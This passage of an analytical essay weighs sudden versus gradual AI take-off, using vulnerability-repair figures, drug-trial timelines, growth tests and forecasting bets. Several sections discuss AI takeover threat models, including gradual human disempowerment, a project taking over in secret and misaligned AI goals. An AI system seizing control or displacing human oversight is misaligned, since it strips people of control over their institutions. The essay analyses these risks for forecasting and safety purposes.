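| Mid-2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September, from the public list | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| November, from the public list | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| November, Anthropic's total | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The two November counts cover almost the same number of reports, but one includes nearly three times as many fixes as the other. Anthropic notes that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice, which may explain part of the gap. If the mid-2026 figures use Anthropic's method, as seems likely, the share of flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled by November. Repairs sped up, but the number of unfixed flaws still tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

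The public figures also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Large companies may be keeping pace while the volunteers whose code they use fall behind. The security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge its results.

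Finding a possible flaw is also easier than showing that it matters. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its AI's findings and didn't have enough people to check the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. By November the AI had produced 37,966 findings, most of which Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 didn't describe security flaws. Anthropic, however, says that 94% of the findings it has checked overall are genuine flaws.

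The head start was short. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Most of the serious flaws the company had reported by late May were probably still unfixed, so open-source defenders depended on those safeguards, and on rivals not catching up, for much longer than nine weeks.

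So far the damage from these flaws seems small. VulnCheck linked 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Defenders may have fixed the flaws first, or few of them may have been useful to attackers.

Buterin could still be right about the long run. Suppose a program contains 1,000 old flaws, and its developers fix 20 a month but add 5 new ones. Clearing the backlog would take more than five years. If AI helped them fix 200 a month, it would take about five months. The danger is greatest when AI has made flaws easy to find but hasn't yet made them easy to repair. The figures suggest that open-source software was in this position in 2026.

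### Medicine and untested ideas

Medicine has delays that better software can't remove. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had discovered with AI, in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which means late 2029 at the earliest. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months, but drug regulators remain "excruciatingly slow".

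AI could still make medicine much more productive without shortening any trial. If it doubled the share of experimental drugs that work, patients would eventually get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would take as long to reach them as it does now. Governments and companies can also move faster in an emergency. 80,000 Hours quotes Buterin's example of the COVID-19 vaccines, which researchers developed within a year using technology that had matured over the previous decade.

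These delays affect his plan for stopping epidemics. Filters and lamps don't need years of drug trials, but a treatment that strengthens the immune system probably does. Without that treatment, transmission falls by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 instead of 18. Each measles case would then infect between 1 and 1.5 other people, so the plan would no longer stop measles, even with filters and lamps in every building.

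Other sciences face a milder version of the same problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, testing and checking become the bottleneck.

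Science can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight, and now has twenty and tests ten, it is testing 25% more ideas while its backlog grows five times as fast. AI may also help scientists choose which ideas to test, in which case little is lost by leaving the weaker ones untested. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and can't show whether they are choosing well, but it suggests that many now have more ideas than they can test.

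### Which fields lag, and for how long

Fields keep pace with AI best when one organisation can find a problem, test a solution and put it into use on its own computers. Mozilla can do this with Firefox, and AI companies can do much of it with their own research. Open-source maintainers also work on computers, but they have too little time to check the reports of flaws they receive, which delays repairs. AI could shorten this delay suddenly if it became good enough to check and repair flaws without their help.

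Laboratory science and drug development will probably lag for longer, since cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover. Upgrading buildings falls in between. Installing air filters requires no new discovery, and robots could speed up the work, but someone has to pay for it.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will pay for defences in time. In a reply that appears in Kokotajlo's discussion, he asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed while using chatbots. He noted that even COVID-19 hadn't led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. Buterin's defences could therefore fail to appear even if AI made them cheap and no hostile AI interfered. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build more capable AI, but the owner of an office block gets little of the benefit when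 cleaner air in the building protects the rest of the city.

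## What a fluid transition would look like, and how to test for it

Even a fluid transition would be uneven, because software companies can release a fix in days while building owners take years to fit air filters. At a car insurer, for example, AI might first take over parts of jobs. It studies the photographs, compares the damage with the driver's account and drafts a letter, while a claims handler still decides what to pay. Then the complements expand as the company connects its old databases, retrains its staff and buys more computing power, and garages start sending their estimates in a form that AI can check.

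Within months, rival insurers and fraudsters have similar systems. The fraudsters use theirs to fake photographs of dented doors, and a few months later the insurers have AI that spots the fakes. The regulator keeps changing its rules, but each one suits the AI of a year or two earlier. It first requires a person to sign every refusal. Two years later it drops that rule for small claims, because staff are signing without reading. Later still, it requires a second AI, from a different supplier, to review the first one's refusals.

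Every new ability starts this process again, until AI is far better than any person at everything the company does. But nobody can say when control of the company passed from people to AI. If AI decides 5% of claims in one year, then 20%, 50%, 80% and 99% in later years, a historian could pick the year when it first decided most claims, the year when no person could follow its reasons, or the year when the last claims handler retired. Hospitals, courts and armies would reach the same points in different years.

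A sudden transition would look different in most respects:

| | Fluid transition | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs just before AI overtakes every expert | AI already does most tasks in many of them | Most are much as they were |
| World economy | Growth climbs through 5%, 10% and 20% a year | Growth stays near 3% until take-off |
| Rival developers | They stay a few months behind | They fall hopelessly behind within weeks |
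| Defences | They arrive within months of each new threat | They arrive too late to matter |
| Laws and institutions | They change several times along the way | The old ones are still in force at the end |
| Looking back | Historians disagree about the date by years | Historians can name the week |

A real transition could mix the two columns. For example, rivals might stay close together throughout a take-off that lasts only weeks.

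### Where the two look alike

The two kinds of transition differ mainly before AI reaches human level, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains. In Bostrom's version of a sudden take-off, progress speeds up abruptly when AI can do everything a person can, and again when AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself. In a continuous take-off, weaker systems cause smaller accelerations first. Once AI is well past human level, progress is about equally fast in both. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, that was one of the smaller accelerations, which favours the continuous version but doesn't rule out a jump later.

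Economic figures would separate the two much later than research figures would. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* offers a simple model in which AI can replace people in any job, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output triples every year. World output then grows by about 4%, 6%, 11%, 24%, 53% and 101% in six successive years. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, growth in the four years up to and including the doubling is about 3%, 4%, 14% and 100%.

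In the year when growth is 4%, an economist can't tell these two worlds apart, because both look like a healthy boom. But the year in which the economy doubles will come five years later in the first world and two years later in the second.

### Gradual need not mean slow or safe

Even the slower of those examples takes the world from an ordinary boom to annual doubling in about the length of one parliament. A gradual transition can also end badly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over.

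Their argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present: people vote and choose what to buy, and these systems need people to work in them. The second is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human labour. Pay for work has made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, most people lose that source of influence. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

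Each step towards this outcome could make sense for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't. Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and income tax when they employ people, but few such rules when they use AI. A student who expects AI to take over a profession won't train for it, and the shortage of trained people then makes AI more necessary. A government could try to protect jobs, but the companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to persuade it not to.

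Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the *relative* form, people remain rich, perhaps through investments or state payments, but have less and less say in the economy. In the *absolute* form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The relative form could be hard to notice, since growth would be high and most people might be better off than before.

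Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios assume a passive society, with plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and almost none that holds it back. In his view, some people would form bonds with AI systems and defend them, while others would resist them as a threat to their freedom, and the two camps might seriously clash. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, the belief that a Singularity is coming could set off a political upheaval that redirects or stops AI before any Singularity arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

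This is a version of the static-world objection, aimed at people who expect gradual change. The criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and organise, and answer that the pressures in business, politics and culture reinforce one another. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but he can't say when it would come or whether it would succeed, and he accepts that an upheaval could strengthen the existing order. His more useful point is that steady progress in AI could still produce a sudden break in society.

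### Whether a hard take-off could be gentler

Sarma thinks the phrase "intelligence explosion" misleads people into picturing destruction, and that a hard take-off by an AI with the right goals would disrupt society less than a soft one. This is somewhat persuasive, because in a soft take-off society might spend years relying on systems that can reorganise a pension scheme but can't foresee everything that could go wrong.

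The case against this depends on how likely the designers are to succeed the first time. In an invented example, they have a 70% chance of getting the goals right at the first attempt, and a soft take-off gives them time to correct half of their failures. The chance of a good outcome is then 85% in a soft take-off and 70% in a hard one. Accepting a 15-point higher risk of permanent failure in return for fewer mistakes along the way seems a very bad trade.

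Another of Sarma's own points weakens his conclusion. He notes that an AI with the right goals can satisfy everyone only if there are enough resources. Two people who each want an apple may well quarrel if there is only one. After a three-day take-off, the AI would be enormously more intelligent but would still have only the previous week's farms, houses and power stations to share out. A soft take-off gives the economy time to produce more.

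### Christiano's growth test

Kokotajlo records the exact form of Christiano's test, by which a take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A companion version requires an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and doubling in one year requires 100%. For the companion version, the figures are about 9% and 41%. The world economy in which AI output triples passes the main test, because its total output rises to about 2.2 times its starting level in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The economy in which AI output grows tenfold fails, because its total output rises to only about 1.26 times its starting level.

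Someone who expects a fluid transition should predict a pass, while Yudkowsky predicts a fail. There is no result yet. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. At 3.1%, output takes about 23 years to double. Growth would have to be about six times as fast for output to double in four years.

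Christiano recently changed his mind and now thinks an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months. That would leave no time for a four-year doubling beforehand, so the transition would count as sudden by his own test, which he designed to show that it would be gradual.

A bet from August 2026 could give an earlier result. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per head would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and another opponent staked $240,000 against it. These odds imply a 20% chance of such growth. For comparison, the IMF forecasts that total American output will grow by 2.3% in each of 2026 and 2027.

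The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) are a good model for other forecasts. They name the official statistics that will settle the bet. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count, and they divide output by the number of humans, even if officials one day include AI systems in the population.

A win for MacAskill's side would be good evidence for a fluid transition, because AI would have transformed a large economy while statisticians were still measuring it. We would learn much less if Moll's side won, since that result would fit both slow diffusion and a sudden take-off that hadn't started yet.

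Some forecasters avoid this problem by measuring what AI can do instead of what the economy produces. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an older forecast, estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and about an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. For AI research tasks alone, the chances fall to about 30% and 70%, because research is likely to start being automated earlier.

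This measure has a weakness, because there is no agreed way to tell when AI has reached 20%. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026 could serve as a rough starting point. A take-off of under three years would then have to finish by August 2029. But leading a task under supervision is different from being able to do it alone.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs of an approaching Singularity would appear in ordinary economic statistics. He defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in about four years.

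He argues that better computers can't produce such growth by themselves, because people can't eat the output of a phone. Whether it happens depends on how easily producers can replace labour and other inputs with "information capital", such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose information capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 14% more of it per worker, they spend a larger share of their money on it, and the elasticity is above 1. If they use only 9% more, they spend a smaller share, and the elasticity is below 1.

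This determines whether growth speeds up, because the growth of output is roughly

capital's share of income × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

"Effective" capital is adjusted for quality, so a computer that is twice as fast counts double. Suppose the workforce is constant and effective capital grows by 10% a year. If capital receives 40% of income, output grows by 4% a year, and if it receives 80%, output grows by 8%. Firms also invest some of the extra output in more capital, so capital starts to grow faster. Capital's share keeps rising towards 100% and growth has no limit if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, capital's share falls and better computers eventually make almost no difference.

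In Nordhaus's simulation, technology improves capital by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades and goes off the chart after about 70 years. He then looked for signs of this process in American data up to about 2015:

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching Singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
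| Productivity | Grows faster and faster | No: about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Yes, but would reach 80% only in about 2100 |
| Capital compared with output | Rises faster and faster | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Yes, but over a century away from 80% |
| Productivity outside the computer industry | Speeds up, revealing gains that official figures miss | No |

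He chose 80% because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about the time when capital's share reaches that level.

In a fluid transition, these signs should turn positive years before growth reaches 20%, whereas in a sudden one they could all stay negative until the end. The results up to 2015 are therefore evidence against a Singularity that was already building in the economy, but they provide very little evidence about a sudden one. The dates are also weak forecasts because they extend trends from before modern AI.

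The productivity test still seems negative. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports that, according to the IMF, companies are investing in chips, data centres and power before widespread productivity gains have appeared. This boom will probably raise information capital's share, but it could do so even if the investors are making a mistake. A positive result on the capital-share test therefore means little unless productivity rises as well.

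Capital's share of income is also the figure to watch for gradual disempowerment, because labour's share falls as capital's rises. But in Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth accelerates even as labour's share shrinks towards zero, and by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year. This resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Absolute disempowerment requires something the simulation leaves out, such as competition with AI systems for a fixed supply of land.

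### Leads, secrets and countermeasures

Growth figures arrive late, and even people living through a Singularity may not agree on whether it is happening. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, points out that AI took about three years to go from adding numbers unreliably to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, yet nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He doubts that an explosion would be easy to distinguish from today's fast progress. Three other measures give direct evidence of whether the rest of the world is keeping up, and they don't require agreement on what counts as a Singularity.

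One test is the best developer's lead over its followers. The lead should grow if a sudden take-off is beginning, but stay at a few months in a fluid transition. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. So far, these figures support a fluid transition.

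A lead needs to be measured in ability as well as in months, because the same delay means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. The four-month lag of open models corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's capability index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, four months of progress would be less than 5 points. The leaders have probably been improving faster than usual this year, or in larger steps, so their followers could be as close in time as before but further behind in ability.

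The gap between a company's internal models and its public ones is harder to measure. Suppose a company always keeps a model in-house for six months before releasing it, so the public is half a year's progress behind. If progress becomes four times as fast, the same six-month delay leaves the public behind by two years' progress at the old pace. The gap should widen if one project is going to take over in secret, and stay small and fairly steady if the transition is fluid.

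Nobody publishes this figure regularly. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can get the data when a company lets them. Companies could report the score of their best internal model every three months, even without saying how they built it. Until they do, the public evidence for a fluid transition will be missing important data.

The last measure is the delay between a new capability and its countermeasure. This delay needs to be shorter than the time the capability takes to reach people who would misuse it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an idea of that time for computer security. In October 2026, the best open model was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Defenders with early access to the best closed models therefore have roughly half a year before anyone can download something similar.

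In November, seven months after Project Glasswing began, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers of open-source software still had no known fix. Mozilla's quick repairs to Firefox show that a well-staffed organisation can do far better. In a fluid transition, the share of flaws that defenders fix in time should rise as AI gets better at repairs. If that share falls with each new generation of models, defences are not keeping pace, even if AI itself improves smoothly.

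### How each side can avoid being wrong

People who expect a sudden take-off can respond to any amount of steady progress by saying that progress will look gradual until take-off begins. They may well be right, since the tenfold example looks normal until two years before the end. But if their theory is consistent with anything that could happen before take-off, then nothing that happens before it is evidence for the theory.

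If productivity hasn't risen by 2030, their opponents can say that the effects are only delayed because companies are still reorganising, as factory owners were in 1900. They can say the same in 2035 and 2045.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet in November 2021. Yudkowsky suggested that a four-year doubling of the world economy was more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own. They had trouble betting on this because, if Yudkowsky was right, he could collect only just before the world ended. Christiano proposed paying him once it was clear that there was no time left for four years of fast growth, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

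Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, for their bet. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard take-off from 30% to 50%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

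The size of that update is about right if the two forecasts fairly represent the two views. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so it should double the odds of a hard take-off from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46%. But even a carefully written bet on a side issue can't settle much. Christiano warned beforehand that people would learn little from the contest about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems with AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) added that the five of six problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do.

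### What to commit to in advance

Better commitments would use measures more directly related to the dispute. The thresholds below are suggestions, and each side might reasonably want to change them, as long as it does so before the results arrive.

| Measure | Evidence against a sudden transition | Evidence against a fluid transition |
|---|---|---|
| World output | It doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one | AI overtakes experts in every field while growth is still below 5% a year |
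| Pace of AI research | AI does all the research at a leading company for two years, and progress becomes less than three times as fast | Ten years' progress at the earlier rate happens within one year |
| Lead | Open models stay within seven months of the leader throughout those two years | The leader gets more than 14 months ahead, in public or in-house |
| Software flaws | Over several generations of AI, defenders fix most serious flaws before open models can find them | The share that defenders fix in time keeps falling, even with AI's help |

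Most of the evidence in this table that would count against a sudden transition can appear only after AI has automated its own research. Until then, people who expect a sudden transition should at least say how large they think the warning signs would be. If they expect none, they should accept that years without warning signs don't support their view. They should also say how long after full automation they would wait before giving up the idea. Two years would be a generous limit, since some of them expect the transition to take days.

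People who argue that slow diffusion will delay AI's effects should say how long they expect the delay to last. If they think AI will take about four decades to spread, as electric motors did, they should expect little sign of it in productivity before the 2040s and accept that a surge in 2030 would prove them wrong. Those who expect it to spread faster should name an earlier date, and admit they overrated AI if productivity hasn't surged by then.

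Both sides also need to say what happens to their forecasts if people deliberately slow AI down. Jedlička notes that a prediction of the Singularity can defeat itself by frightening people into preventing it. If governments stopped large training runs in 2027, a calm decade afterwards would show that the ban had worked, but almost nothing about how fast AI would have improved without it.
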